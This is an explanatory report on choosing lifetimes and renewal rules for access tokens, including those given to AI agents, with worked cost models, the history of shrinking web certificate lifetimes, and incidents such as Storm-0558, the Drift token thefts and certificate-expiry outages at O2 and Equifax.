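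None of these drafts is binding yet. An IETF draft expires after six months unless updated, and Watson's latest version, from July 2026, expires on 7 January 2027. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work on agent identity with a concept paper in February 2026. The paper set no requirements but asked for comments on how existing identity standards could apply to agents.

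## Choosing the lifetime and deciding who may renew it

None of the main token standards sets a maximum lifetime, so whoever issues a token has to choose one. The choice depends on four estimates. Suppose an agent spends 16 hours every night matching a company's invoices to its payments, and the company estimates:

- **The length of the task:** 16 hours.
- **The harm a thief could do with the token:** $5,000 an hour.
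- **The time it would take to notice a theft:** one day.
- **The cost if the token lapses in mid-task:** $2,000, because the job has to start again.

These figures are invented, but the conflict between them is typical. A shorter lifetime leaves a thief less time to use a stolen token but gives the job more chances to fail at a renewal. The company has to choose the renewal rule at the same time, because a five-minute token gives little protection if its holder can renew it forever.

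### How many stolen tokens still work

Suppose every token lasts for a time *T*, and thieves copy *r* tokens a day, each at a random point in its life. A stolen token then has anywhere from nothing to *T* left, or *T*/2 on average. Over 100 days, thieves steal 100*r* tokens, which work for a total of 100*r* × *T*/2 days. Dividing by the 100 days gives the average number of stolen tokens that work at any moment:

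average number of live stolen tokens = *rT*/2

For ten thefts a day, the results are:

| Lifetime | Live stolen tokens, on average |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.02 |
| 1 hour | 0.2 |
| 8 hours | 1.7 |
| 1 day | 5 |
| 90 days | 450 |

An average of 0.2 means that for most of the day no stolen token works at all.

The formula holds when thefts come at a steady rate, every verifier enforces the deadline exactly, and nothing else stops the thief. If thieves always copy tokens at the moment of issue, the average doubles to *rT*. A verifier's clock tolerance adds its full length to the time each stolen token works. A five-minute token with five minutes of tolerance therefore works for an average of 7.5 minutes after a theft instead of 2.5.

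Detection can shorten this time if somebody then revokes the token and verifiers learn of it. If the whole process always takes a time *d* shorter than the lifetime *T*, a stolen token works for *d* − *d*²/(2*T*) on average. With 90-day tokens and a one-day delay, the number of live stolen tokens falls from 450 to about 10. But if one theft in ten goes unnoticed, the number is about 54, and unnoticed thefts account for more than four-fifths of them. Revoking a token after a day doesn't help if tokens last an hour, since they expire before anyone reacts.

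If the thief takes a refresh token and can pass the issuer's other checks, *T* is the lifetime of the whole grant. With 90-day grants, ten such thefts a day again leave 450 thieves with access, even if each access token lasts five minutes. If the grants never end, the number grows by ten a day until somebody intervenes.

### What short lifetimes cost a long job

The invoice job needs a working token for 16 hours. Suppose each request to the issuer succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, and the agent doesn't retry, so a single failure ends the job. With one-hour tokens the agent makes 16 requests, counting the first, and the job has a 0.999¹⁶, or about 98 percent, chance of finishing. With five-minute tokens it makes 192 requests, and the chance falls to about 83 percent.

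Suppose also that thieves steal one token for every 10,000 hours that such jobs run. The expected costs per job are then:

| Lifetime | Misuse | Failed renewals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $0.33 | $350 | $350 |
| 1 hour | $4 | $32 | $36 |
| 2 hours | $8 | $16 | $24 |
| 4 hours | $16 | $8 | $24 |
| 16 hours | $64 | $2 | $66 |

The total cost is lowest at the lifetime where the two costs are equal. This is roughly √(2*pC*/*rH*), where *p* is the chance that a renewal fails, *C* is the cost of a lapse, *r* is the number of thefts per hour of running and *H* is the harm per hour. Here it comes to 2.8 hours. Rough estimates are good enough because of the square root. If the company underestimates the harm by a factor of four, it chooses a lifetime only twice as long as it should be.

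Letting the agent retry a failed renewal changes the answer far more. If a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, both fail only once in a million times. Failed renewals with five-minute tokens then cost about 40 cents per job instead of $350, and five minutes becomes the cheapest lifetime in the table. A team should therefore make renewal reliable before it shortens a lifetime. But the calculation is too optimistic when the issuer is down, because every attempt then fails.

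The harm estimate should also account for how quickly a thief can act. A thief who can copy a customer database in the first minute does the same damage with a five-minute token as with a five-hour one. A short lifetime still stops someone who finds the token in an old log, but to limit the damage from a fast thief, the company has to restrict what the token permits.

### Leases

The classic analysis of this trade-off concerns file caching rather than theft. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) studied workstations that keep local copies of files from a central server. Checking with the server before every read slows everything down, but a workstation that never checks may use an out-of-date copy. Their solution was the lease, which gives a workstation certain rights over a file for a limited time.

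Suppose a workstation takes a ten-second lease on a program file, which lets it read its own copy during that time without checking with the server. If someone wants to install a new version, the server must first get the workstation's approval. If the workstation has crashed or the network is down, the server waits at most ten seconds for the lease to expire, after which it can safely make the change without approval.

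Gray and Cheriton calculated how traffic falls as leases get longer. If a workstation reads *R* times a second and its lease lasts *t* seconds, each request to the server covers the read that prompted it and about *Rt* more, so requests fall to 1/(1 + *Rt*) of their number without a lease. In a recording of real work on the V system, *R* was 0.864, so a ten-second lease cut requests to about 10 percent. By the same formula, a 30-second lease would cut them to 4 percent. Most of the benefit comes in the first few seconds, and even a lease that never expired would have reduced the server's total traffic by only a few percent more.

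The same reasoning applies to tokens. An agent that calls a service every few seconds needs far fewer renewals with a five-minute token than with a ten-second one. An agent that calls once an hour needs a new token for each call whether the lifetime is five minutes or fifty, so it may as well use the five-minute token.

Gray and Cheriton also found that a very short lease can be worse than none. The time the lease takes to arrive and an allowance for clock differences reduce its useful life. If they use up the whole term, the holder gains nothing, but other users still have to wait for the lease to end.

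They also describe how a server can recover from a crash that erases its record of the leases it has granted. The simplest method is to save the longest term it ever granted and delay all changes for that long after restarting, so one very long lease would slow down everybody. Similarly, a token issuer that loses its records must wait out the longest lifetime it ever allowed before it can be sure that all the old tokens have expired. This is a good reason to set a firm maximum and refuse exceptions.

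The ten-second figure itself doesn't apply to software credentials. Gray and Cheriton assumed that workstations obey their leases, and they excluded arbitrary failures. They measured the delays a long lease causes, whereas the main risk of a long-lived token is what a thief can do with it. Their recording also covered only one workstation, and they had limited experience of leases in daily use.

### How web certificates got shorter

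Web certificates are a large practical test of shorter lifetimes. A website uses a certificate to prove to browsers that it controls its domain name, and anyone who steals the matching private key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires. The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body of certificate issuers and browser makers, sets the maximum lifetime. Its first rules allowed 60 months.

Ristić (2025), in *Certificate Lifetimes to Shrink to Just Forty-Seven Days*, recalls that issuers refused to accept shorter lifetimes voluntarily in 2020, and that Apple then forced a limit of 398 days on them. The next reduction met much less resistance. In CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), which Apple proposed, 25 issuers voted for a limit of 47 days, five abstained and none voted against. All four browser makers that voted supported it. Davidson (2025), in *TLS Certificate Lifetimes Will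 Officially Reduce to 47 Days*, gives the schedule, to which the last column adds half of each lifetime:

| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime | Average time left after a theft |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 398 days | 199 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 100 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 50 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 23.5 days |

Each limit applies only to new certificates. Stanford University told its website owners that older ones would keep working. A 398-day certificate issued in early March 2026, for example, is valid until April 2027. Anyone who shortens a lifetime after a scare faces the same delay, unless they also revoke the credentials already in use.

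Besides theft, the ballot's proposers were concerned that the facts recorded in a certificate can change after it is issued. A company that sells its domain name, for example, may still hold a valid certificate for it. Delegated access becomes outdated in the same way when an employee changes jobs.

Frequent renewal helps with this only if somebody rechecks the facts. Before the ballot, one check of who controlled a domain was valid for 398 days, long enough to cover about eight 47-day certificates in a row. The ballot therefore also reduces that period, in stages, to ten days.

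Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, has gone further by offering certificates that last 160 hours (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). A key stolen at a random time can then be misused for 80 hours on average. These certificates are optional for sites that use a name but compulsory for those that use a numerical internet address, because such addresses change hands more often. Let's Encrypt has no plan to make them the default because not every website has automated its renewals, but it is reducing its default lifetime from 90 days to 45 over several years.

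Short lifetimes also create more work for the issuer. *Short-Lived Certificates Coming to Let's Encrypt* (Schneier on Security, 2024) quotes Let's Encrypt as preparing in case it has to issue 20 times as many certificates.

### Whether a short life can replace revocation

An issuer can revoke a certificate early, but this protects only browsers that learn of the revocation. McPherrin calls revocation unreliable and says that many users stay exposed until the certificate expires. The 2025 ballot's proposers made the same argument. For revocation to work, somebody has to report the problem, the issuer has to act in time, and the browser has to check the certificate's status and get an answer. Expiry needs only the date in the certificate and a browser that checks it. The proposers called the enforcement of expiry "incredibly reliable," though they gave no measured failure rate.

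The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC063v4* (2023) had already allowed a short life to take the place of revocation. It freed issuers from having to revoke certificates that lasted at most ten days, a limit that fell to seven days in March 2026. The original limit matched existing rules, under which a browser could rely on an issuer's list of revoked certificates for up to ten days. A thief might therefore have had that long even against a browser that checked the list.

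The main objection came up before the vote, in an email discussion reproduced in *Following up* (Thayer, 2022). Martijn Katerbarg of the issuer Sectigo pointed out that the rules required revocation within 24 hours after some key thefts. He asked whether members were ready to leave a stolen key usable for up to ten days instead.

Ryan Dickson of Google Chrome replied that many browsers would not detect the revocation anyway. Chrome did not check individual certificates with their issuers by default, and fewer than 0.1 percent of the users Google could measure had that check switched on. Firefox skipped revocation checks for certificates that lasted less than ten days. Even a browser that does check usually needs a rule for when no response arrives, and an attacker who controls the network can block the response.

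Dickson's reply is convincing for most of the web, where a site's owner cannot make visitors' browsers check for revocation. It is weaker for browsers that do check, as Apple's did by default at the time. A website can attach a recent statement from the issuer that its certificate is still good, so the browser doesn't have to ask. Thayer, who also represented an issuer, feared that fewer issuers would offer these statements once the rules made them optional.

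Unlike a website, a company that runs both the issuer and the verifiers for its agents' tokens can require every verifier to check for revocation and refuse a token when no answer comes. It should do this for a payment system, as well as keeping lifetimes short, because even five minutes of misuse is expensive. For less sensitive services, it may reasonably rely on expiry alone.

### Who may renew

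A lifetime limits access only if renewal can fail for a good reason. If the issuer renews a five-minute token whenever the agent requests it, the agent can collect 105,120 tokens in a year without anyone deciding that it still needs access. The agent then effectively has standing access, which ends only if somebody tells the issuer to refuse the next renewal.

Gray and Cheriton noticed a harmless version of this. A workstation that renews its leases in advance reads files faster, but it keeps renewing them even when idle, and other users have to wait for it. If it renews only when someone reads the file, an unused lease expires.

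They also proposed having the server itself renew the leases on widely shared files, by sending regular extensions to every workstation at once. As long as nobody changes those files, the ten-second leases never expire. To change a file, the server leaves it out of the next extension and waits for the leases to lapse. An issuer could similarly end a compromised agent's access by no longer renewing its credential, without having to reach the agent. However, access would continue by default until someone intervened.

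| Renewal rule | Access continues if | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | The holder asks | A forgotten agent or a thief can ask indefinitely |
| Heartbeat | A regular signal shows that the task is still running | Whoever controls the source of the signal controls the access |
| Human decision | A person approves an extension | The person may be asleep, or approve from habit |

Automatic renewal is safer if the issuer checks something relevant each time. A website operator can renew a certificate automatically, but has to prove at intervals that they still control the domain. For an agent, the issuer would check that the user still has an account and that the task is still open.

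A heartbeat is a regular signal that a program or person is still active. Suppose the company's scheduling system, which starts and stops the invoice job, sends one every minute, and the issuer refuses to renew if it has received none for three minutes. If the job stops, the agent can get its last five-minute token just before the three minutes end, so its access ends within eight minutes, plus any clock tolerance. The scheduler should send the heartbeats rather than the agent, because an attacker who controls the agent could keep sending them. Heartbeats also show only that the job is running, which it may continue to do after nobody wants it to.

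Asking a person to approve each renewal gives the strongest check but interrupts them most. Hourly renewals would mean 15 requests during the invoice job, some in the middle of the night. A person who has approved 14 of them is unlikely to read the last one carefully. A better design lets the agent renew automatically up to a fixed limit and requires a person's approval only if the job needs longer. The agent may request that extension but should not be able to approve it.

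### A minefield with a limited number of renewals

In the US Army's Modular Pack Mine System, soldiers place a container on the ground, and it scatters its mines on their command. The mines are set to destroy themselves after four hours, but an operator with a remote control can restart the countdown up to three times, for a nominal maximum of 16 hours.

Each extension requires a new human decision and a working radio link at a range of 300 to 1,000 metres. If the unit retreats, the operator is killed or an enemy jams the signal, no restart arrives and the mines should destroy themselves on schedule. The operator can also destroy them early by command, for example to let the unit counterattack through the minefield. The system therefore combines expiry with renewal and revocation, but only expiry works without the radio.

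The operator may have to restart the countdown before four hours have passed, since American scatterable mines on the four-hour setting generally start to explode after 3 hours and 12 minutes. If that applies here and each restart begins a new four-hour countdown, an operator who wants to keep every mine has to restart within 3 hours and 12 minutes each time. With three restarts, the last mines would explode at most 13 hours and 36 minutes after the first countdown began, not 16 hours. Software has the same problem when clocks differ, so a program should renew its token before any verifier might refuse it.

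How well a limit on restarts works also depends on where the system counts them. If only the remote control keeps count, a second remote control might be able to start again from zero, whereas a count inside each mine would apply no matter who sent the signal. To limit token renewals, the issuer likewise has to keep the count in its own records, where the agent cannot reset it.

### Settings for the invoice job

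For the overnight job, the company could limit the whole grant to 20 hours, which covers the 16 hours of work and some delay. The issuer renews the token automatically while the scheduler's heartbeats continue, and a person must approve any renewal beyond that limit. Because the company takes a day to notice a theft, the limit will usually end the thief's access first.

If the agent starts trying to renew halfway through a token's life and keeps trying, isolated renewal failures hardly matter. The difference between five-minute and one-hour tokens then depends mostly on how often the issuer is down. One-hour tokens cost about $3.70 more per job in expected misuse, but they remain valid through any outage shorter than half an hour, whereas five-minute tokens fail in every outage longer than five minutes.

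For a job that runs every night, one issuer outage a year lasting five to 30 minutes adds about $3.70 per job to the cost of five-minute tokens, which cancels their advantage over one-hour tokens. If the issuer has more than one such outage a year, the company should choose one-hour tokens. If a thief could do $50,000 of damage an hour instead of $5,000, it would take about ten such outages a year to justify the longer lifetime.

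## Credentials that kept working past their intended end

The company with the overnight invoice job could choose a sensible lifetime and still be exposed, because a deadline works only if services enforce it and nobody extends it. In 2023, attackers used a signing key that Microsoft had meant to retire two years earlier. The same year, researchers found a storage link whose expiry someone had extended to 2051. In 2025, thieves took tokens that a chat service held for hundreds of its customers, including refresh tokens that could be exchanged for new tokens. In all three cases, access continued until somebody noticed and revoked it.

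### The signing key from 2016

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. It downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. Investigators link the group to the Chinese government. The group had stolen a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to make its own tokens, which Microsoft's email service accepted as genuine. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major cyber incidents.

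Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed because making its consumer key systems more secure proved unexpectedly difficult. The key belonged to the consumer login system, which was more than 20 years old. Engineers replaced that system's keys by hand, and infrequently. Microsoft had automated key replacement in its newer system for business accounts and intended to do the same for consumer accounts, but had not done so by 2023. After a major cloud outage in 2021, which Microsoft linked to the manual process, it stopped replacing consumer keys. It also had no automated way to alert the responsible teams to the age of active keys.

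The key therefore never had an expiry in the strict sense. Microsoft planned to retire it in March 2021, but it would stop working only if an engineer removed it. Replacing keys had caused an outage that customers noticed, while leaving the old key in place caused no visible trouble for two years. The Board called the decision to stop replacing keys, and the failure to prioritize automation, troubling examples of how Microsoft weighed security risks.

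The expiry times in the forged tokens gave no protection either. Even a verifier that rejected any token valid for more than five minutes would not have stopped the attackers, since they could have forged a new five-minute token for every visit.

A separate mistake let the attackers move from consumer email to government email. At customers' request, Microsoft had provided one place where programs could find the public keys for both login systems. But it did not adequately update the software libraries that check tokens, so some of them could not distinguish the two kinds of key. Exchange Online, the business email service, then accepted tokens signed with a consumer key, much like the mix-up Bertocci warned of.

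### Whether retirement would have stopped the intrusion

The Board named three measures that would have kept the 2016 key from being valid in 2023: continuing to replace keys by hand, finishing the automation, and setting up alerts for ageing keys. The Board's claim is convincing for this key. Whether the measures would have prevented the intrusion depends on when the group stole the key. Microsoft examined 46 hypotheses but could not tell the Board how or when the theft happened.

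Microsoft's leading hypothesis is that the theft was connected to an earlier break-in, in which the same group used an engineer's account to enter the company's corporate network between April and August 2021. If so, retiring the key on schedule would have made it useless before the group arrived. But Microsoft has no direct evidence for the connection. In September 2023 it published a detailed version of the theory, in which the key leaked through a file saved during a system crash. It soon realized it had not found any such file containing the key, but did not correct the account until March 2024.

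If the group instead stole the key in early 2023, it would probably have taken whichever key was current, and retiring the old one would have made no difference. Replacing keys often helps in either case, and the Board suggests monthly as an example. A key stolen at a random point in its month would then work for about 15 days on average, plus however long verifiers kept accepting it after it was replaced. The group could read some mailboxes for at least six weeks, so monthly replacement would have interrupted it unless it could steal the next key the same way.

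Revocation was slow even after the State Department noticed the intrusion. Its analysts saw unusual access on 15 June and told Microsoft the next day, but by the Board's timeline Microsoft did not invalidate the key until 24 June. Between 21 and 24 June, the group got into six more State Department accounts. Microsoft also had to clear stored data from other systems so that credentials derived from the stolen key would stop working.

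After Microsoft revoked the key, its own systems no longer signed anything with it, so any token bearing that signature had to come from the attackers. Microsoft saw them try and fail to make new tokens, and it used the key to trace which accounts they had entered. If Microsoft had retired the key in 2021 and logged refused tokens, the first forged token could have alerted it to the attackers in the same way. Instead, the State Department discovered the intrusion because it had paid for extra logging and written its own alert, which few other victims had done.

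### What Microsoft has changed

Within weeks, Microsoft fixed the flaw that let consumer keys open business email and replaced its other signing keys. The larger repairs took years. *Securing our future* (2025) describes them as protection against the methods Microsoft suspects the group used. TechTarget reported that the first changes covered Microsoft's public cloud and its cloud for the US government.

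| Reported in | Signing keys | Checking tokens |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Dedicated security hardware stores the keys for consumer and business accounts, and the system replaces them automatically | |
| April 2025 | The consumer signing service runs on confidential virtual machines, which give it extra isolation | One standard library checks 90% of business-account tokens for Microsoft's own apps |
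| November 2025 | About 95% of the machines that sign business-account tokens have moved to the same protection | Standard libraries check more than 94% of these tokens within Microsoft |

Automatic replacement is the most important of these repairs. An old key used to stay in force if nobody did anything, but now someone would have to interfere with the process to keep one in use. The published summaries don't specify how often Microsoft replaces its keys or how old a key may become, and a customer would need both to work out how long a stolen key could keep working.

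The standard libraries address the other mistake. If every service checks tokens with the same code, Microsoft can correct an error in one place, although an error in that code would also affect every service. In the November figures, other code still handled just under 6 percent of tokens, and a flaw like the one in Exchange Online could remain in that code.

Microsoft also reports progress on stateful validation, in which the issuer records each token it creates and the verifier looks the token up before accepting it. A forged token is not in the records, so the verifier rejects it even if its dates and signature appear valid. Microsoft describes its coverage of critical tokens as high but gives no percentage. As the Cyber Safety Review Board pointed out, the method doesn't work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's login system, so these still need frequent key replacement.

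Microsoft could have used existing methods, since the Board found that every practice it recommended was already in use by at least one major provider. Google rebuilt its login system after a 2009 intrusion that it later connected to the same group. The new system used recorded tokens wherever possible and replaced keys automatically. In Amazon's cloud, the customer's program signs each request, and the signature authorizes only that action. A thief who copies a signed request can repeat it but can't use it for anything else.

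Microsoft's progress figures are all self-reported. Its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says that its wider security programme has reached its target on three objectives, is close on three more and has made significant progress on twelve, but the overview does not say which of these groups includes signing keys. The Board wanted the US government to check each year which of the recommended practices the large providers had adopted, and to publish the results. NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA have drafted recommendations on protecting tokens and signing keys, including how to manage a token from issue to expiry, according to KPMG's *Cybersecurity* (2026), but official guidance remains voluntary.

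### A storage link valid until 2051

Microsoft's cloud storage service, Azure Storage, lets a user share files through a web link that contains a signed token. Anyone who has the link can use it until it expires. Microsoft's AI researchers put such a link on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, so that others could download image-recognition models. The link also opened everything else in the storage account, including 38 terabytes of private data, and let anyone who used it change or delete files. Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, by the cloud security company that found it, gives the dates:

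- **20 July 2020:** the researchers publish the link, with an expiry date of 5 October 2021.
- **6 October 2021:** someone changes the expiry date to 6 October 2051.
- **22 June 2023:** Wiz reports the link to Microsoft.
- **24 June 2023:** Microsoft revokes it.

The original expiry seems to have worked, since someone had to act the next day to restore access. But that person did not have to check what the link opened, and Azure set no upper limit on the new date. The link stayed public for another 626 days and still had more than 28 years to run when Microsoft revoked it. If the extension had been 442 days, like the original period, the link would have lapsed on 22 December 2022, six months before Wiz reported it. Someone would then have had another chance to notice the problem, but might just as easily have extended the link again.

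Microsoft (2023) responded by advising that such links last an hour or less and that programs request new ones when needed. This suits a program, but not a link on a public page, which has to work for someone reading the page a year later. For temporary sharing, Wiz recommends a different type of Azure link that lasts at most seven days, but that would not have suited a permanent download page either.

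A distant expiry date was reasonable for files meant to stay public. The mistake was the link's scope, since a read-only link to the model files alone could have lasted until 2051 without exposing anything private. Wiz therefore also recommends keeping files for outsiders in a separate storage account, where an overly broad link would expose nothing private. The distant expiry date made the mistake much worse, because expiry was the only event that would have prompted someone to review the link.

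Azure's design also made the link hard to revoke. A user creates this type of link on their own computer by signing it with the storage account's key. Azure keeps no record of the link, so an administrator has no list to check. Wiz notes that intruders can exploit this by creating long-lived links to accounts they have broken into. To cancel one link, the administrator has to replace the account key, which also breaks every other link signed with it. Microsoft says owners can revoke access more selectively by attaching links to a policy stored on the server, but according to Wiz that requires a different type of link.

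Microsoft's scan of its own public code for exposed secrets found the link, but the finding was dismissed as a false alarm. Microsoft says it has corrected the cause. GitHub's scanning service had previously looked for Azure links to sensitive content such as private keys, and Microsoft has extended the check to any link with excessive permissions or an expiry date too far in the future. However, the scan happens only after someone has published the link, and it doesn't cover links shared by email. A maximum lifetime enforced by Azure would prevent overlong expiry dates in both cases.

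### The Salesloft Drift thefts

Drift is an AI chat agent owned by the sales-software company Salesloft. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where businesses keep customer records, and Drift held OAuth tokens for these connections. In August 2025, thieves used stolen tokens to copy data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The Hacker News (2025) reported that they had also taken refresh tokens and that Google knew of more than 700 organizations that might be affected.

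The thieves first entered Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. According to the company, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, they later reached Drift's cloud systems and took the customers' tokens from there. This single theft gave them access to hundreds of companies that had each approved the connection separately.

In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), who work on threat intelligence at Google, write that data was stolen from Salesforce instances from 8 August to at least 18 August. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all active access and refresh tokens for Drift. The report gives no token lifetimes, so it is unclear whether any tokens expired during the thefts or whether the thieves needed the refresh tokens to continue.

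Salesforce's *Use the Default Connected App Securely* recommends that access tokens last 15 minutes and refresh tokens 90 days or fewer. The guide covers Salesforce's command-line tool rather than Drift, but it gives some idea of what shorter lifetimes might have achieved. The 90-day limit matters more here because the thieves also had refresh tokens, which can be used to get new access tokens.

Suppose the thieves copied all the refresh tokens at the start of a ten-day campaign, each at a random point in its life, and could not get replacements. The method used earlier for stolen tokens gives these results:

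| Maximum life of the refresh token | Average access during the ten days |
|---|---|
| No limit | 10 days |
| 90 days | 9.4 days |
| 30 days | 8.3 days |
| 10 days | 5 days |
| 1 day | Half a day |

The recommended 90-day limit would have reduced the thieves' access by only about 6 percent. A one-day limit would have reduced it by 95 percent, but every customer would have had to approve Drift again each day, which is impractical for a chat service that runs unattended. If the thieves could return to Drift's systems, they could also take the replacement tokens.

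Restricting where the token could be used worked much better for one intended victim. Okta, which sells login software, blocked the thieves because their request came from an unrecognized internet address, according to Xcitium's *Salesloft-Drift Data Breach*. The 1988 Kerberos ticket used the same idea by including the workstation's address. Such a rule stops a thief at the first attempt instead of after a fixed time, but it has to list the integration's actual servers, because a rule that accepts a whole country is easy to get around. In the Microsoft intrusion, Storm-0558 sometimes worked through machines near its targets, probably to blend in. An address rule also fails if the thief sends requests from inside the vendor's own systems.

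After the Microsoft intrusion, the Cyber Safety Review Board had recommended a related protection that requires the holder of a token to prove that it has a particular secret key. A copied token is then useless by itself. Drift would have had to keep those keys somewhere the thieves could not reach, because they could have taken both if the keys were stored with the tokens.

Revocation worked only for the tokens that investigators knew were stolen. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues reported that the thieves also had tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August to read messages in a very small number of Google accounts. Google then revoked those tokens, more than two weeks after their use, and advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. A one-week token would have expired before anyone knew it needed revoking, although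 not before its use on 9 August.

### Grants that never expire

Some credentials don't expire unless an administrator sets a limit. By default, neither the access token nor the refresh token in Salesforce's command-line tool expires. To set the 15-minute and 90-day limits, an administrator has to install the app in the company's account and edit its policies. A company that skips this step leaves standing access in place, which Salesforce advises against.

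For other connected apps, sources disagree about the default. Jotform's *Understanding Refresh Tokens in Salesforce* says a refresh token is valid until someone revokes it. Replit, a software-development platform, says the default policy may end tokens after a set number of days or a period of inactivity. The default may differ between apps or have changed over time, so administrators should check each app's setting rather than rely on either description.

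Replit's troubleshooting guide also advises customers to remove the limit by making the refresh token valid until revoked. This prevents lapses that would stop the customer's software from working and lead to support requests, but a copy of the token stolen from Replit or the customer could then work indefinitely. Customers complain only about connections that lapse, so the vendor's advice tends to favour long lifetimes.

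Salesforce has since given vendors a way to shorten the token lifetime for their own apps, without relying on each customer to change the setting. Gainsight's *What Can I Do Today?* describes a time-to-live setting for refresh tokens as one of the newest controls for connected apps. Gainsight, which sells software for managing customer relationships, wrote this after a Salesforce security advisory about Gainsight's connected app. Vendors still have to choose the lifetime, and the ten-day calculation suggests that 90 days would do little against thieves who act quickly.

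Unused apps are easier to deal with because ending their access interrupts nobody's work. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that the company has decommissioned 1.4 million of them. Automatic expiry after a set idle period, such as 30 days, could have removed many of these without a special campaign. It would not stop a thief who used a stolen token regularly, because the system would count the thief's requests as activity.

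### Working keys in old files

Larsen and colleagues found that the Drift thieves copied companies' Salesforce records and then searched them for passwords and for keys to other cloud services. Customers often paste such credentials into support requests, which stay in the records long after the problem is solved.

The thieves spent nearly a week in the Salesforce account of one victim, Cloudflare, which runs a network that protects and speeds up websites. Hackread's *Cloudflare Confirms Data Breach Tied to Salesloft Drift and Salesforce* reports that the company found 104 working API tokens, which let programs use a service, in the stolen data. Cloudflare replaced them and found no suspicious activity involving them. But it learned of the theft only on 23 August, after the thieves' known access had ended, so the thieves had working tokens for several days before anyone knew to revoke them.

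Calculating a survival rate from the 104 tokens would require knowing how many others in the data had already stopped working. But the tokens show that old records can hold many working credentials, and a short lifetime is most useful against a thief who searches such records. If each of the 104 tokens had lasted a day, only those pasted in the day before the theft would still have worked.

The storage link also exposed old credentials. Wiz found passwords for Microsoft services and secret keys in the backups of two employees' computers. Microsoft said that both people had since left and that the exposure put no other internal services at risk. If that is correct, either the credentials no longer worked or some other safeguard would have blocked them. Expiry may have limited the damage, but Microsoft could also have withdrawn the passwords when the employees left. It did not explain in its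 account why the other services were safe.

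## When the lapse itself causes harm

Microsoft had some reason for caution when it stopped replacing its consumer signing keys after an outage, because a credential that stops working can also do serious harm. It can shut down a service that people depend on, or disable only the function that protects a service while the service keeps running. Mines can also do harm when they expire, because they self-destruct by exploding.

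### When the service stops

At 4:30 a.m. on 6 December 2018, a certificate expired inside software that the Swedish company Ericsson had supplied to O2, a British mobile operator. The software, which manages customers' connections as they move around, failed at once. O2's customers lost mobile data, and at times some could not make calls or receive messages. The outage lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million of O2's direct customers, according to *O2 network outage* (2019), a decision by the British regulator Ofcom. It also affected customers of smaller operators that use O2's network.

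The failure affected an estimated 11 countries (Tech Monitor, 2018). iTnews' *Expired Ericsson cert causes UK and Japan mega outages* reported that it affected tens of millions of subscribers at O2 and Japan's SoftBank combined. Computer Weekly's *O2 outage highlights importance of software certificate audits* reported that it also affected Transport for London and several health service trusts in Britain.

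Ericsson's *Update on software issue impacting certain customers* (2018) named the expired certificate as the main issue, based on an initial analysis. Ericsson had hardcoded the certificate into the program, so O2 could not simply renew it. O2 did not know about the certificate, and its tests for new software were not designed to find such a fault.

O2's incident team started work within 20 minutes but took about 12 hours to find a fix because the cause was unusual. O2 then restored service in stages to avoid overloading the network, which took nearly 11 more hours. Ofcom concluded that O2 had taken all appropriate steps. It now asks operators how they manage certificate expiry and expects them to get specific assurances from their suppliers.

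A similar failure may have caused the Microsoft 365 outage that began at 15:08 UTC on 31 August 2026 and disrupted email, Teams, file storage and other services. About 43 hours later, Microsoft reported availability above 99 percent, but some users still had trouble on the third day, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft 365 Down?*. The number of people affected is unknown. The outage-tracking site Downdetector received more than 5,000 reports, but such figures count only users who file a report (Avcıoğlu, 2026, *Microsoft email services gradually recover after worldwide disruption*).

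The evidence for an expired certificate is an error message that a reader sent to Born's Tech and Windows World's *EX1464935* (2026). The message listed a particular Microsoft certificate as expired. Microsoft blamed a "core authentication configuration" shared by several services, which neither confirms nor rules out an expired certificate. The message is good evidence that a certificate had expired, but weaker evidence that the expiry started the whole outage.

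In a smaller outage in Australia, a web service that tracks the Senate's business in real time failed for six hours in 2026. The Department of Parliamentary Services confirmed to a Senate committee that an expired certificate was the cause. iTnews' *Errant security certificate behind six-hour Senate web service outage* (2026) gives no number of users. The certificate came from a provider the department didn't normally use and was in a former employee's name. Nobody had documented it or kept the passwords. Staff had to find the cause, prove that the department owned the certificate and renew it with the usual provider.

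### When a protective function stops

Equifax, a large US credit reporting company, had a device that inspected network traffic for signs of attack. The device needed a valid certificate to inspect encrypted traffic, and when the certificate expired, it let that traffic through uninspected. The website where people disputed errors in their credit records kept working, so nobody had a reason to complain.

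Attackers began taking data through that website on 13 May 2017 and continued for 76 days. They ran about 9,000 database queries and moved the results out in small amounts over encrypted connections. GAO's *Data Protection* (2018) put the number affected at no fewer than 145.5 million people in the United States and nearly a million elsewhere. On 29 July, an administrator replaced the certificate and, once inspection resumed, recognized signs of an intrusion. Equifax took the website offline the next day.

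Official reports differ on how long the device had been inactive. GAO says the certificate expired about 10 months before the breach. The House Oversight Committee's *Equifax Report* (2018), by the committee's Republican staff, says the device had been inactive for 19 months.

Part of the gap could come from counting to different dates. If GAO counted to the start of the attack in May, the device had gone about twelve and a half months without inspecting encrypted traffic by the time Equifax replaced the certificate. That still leaves a difference of more than six months. GAO relied on Equifax's account and did not independently verify the company's security controls. The committee's staff reviewed more than 122,000 pages and interviewed three former employees, so their figure has a broader basis. On either figure, the device inspected no encrypted traffic during the attack.

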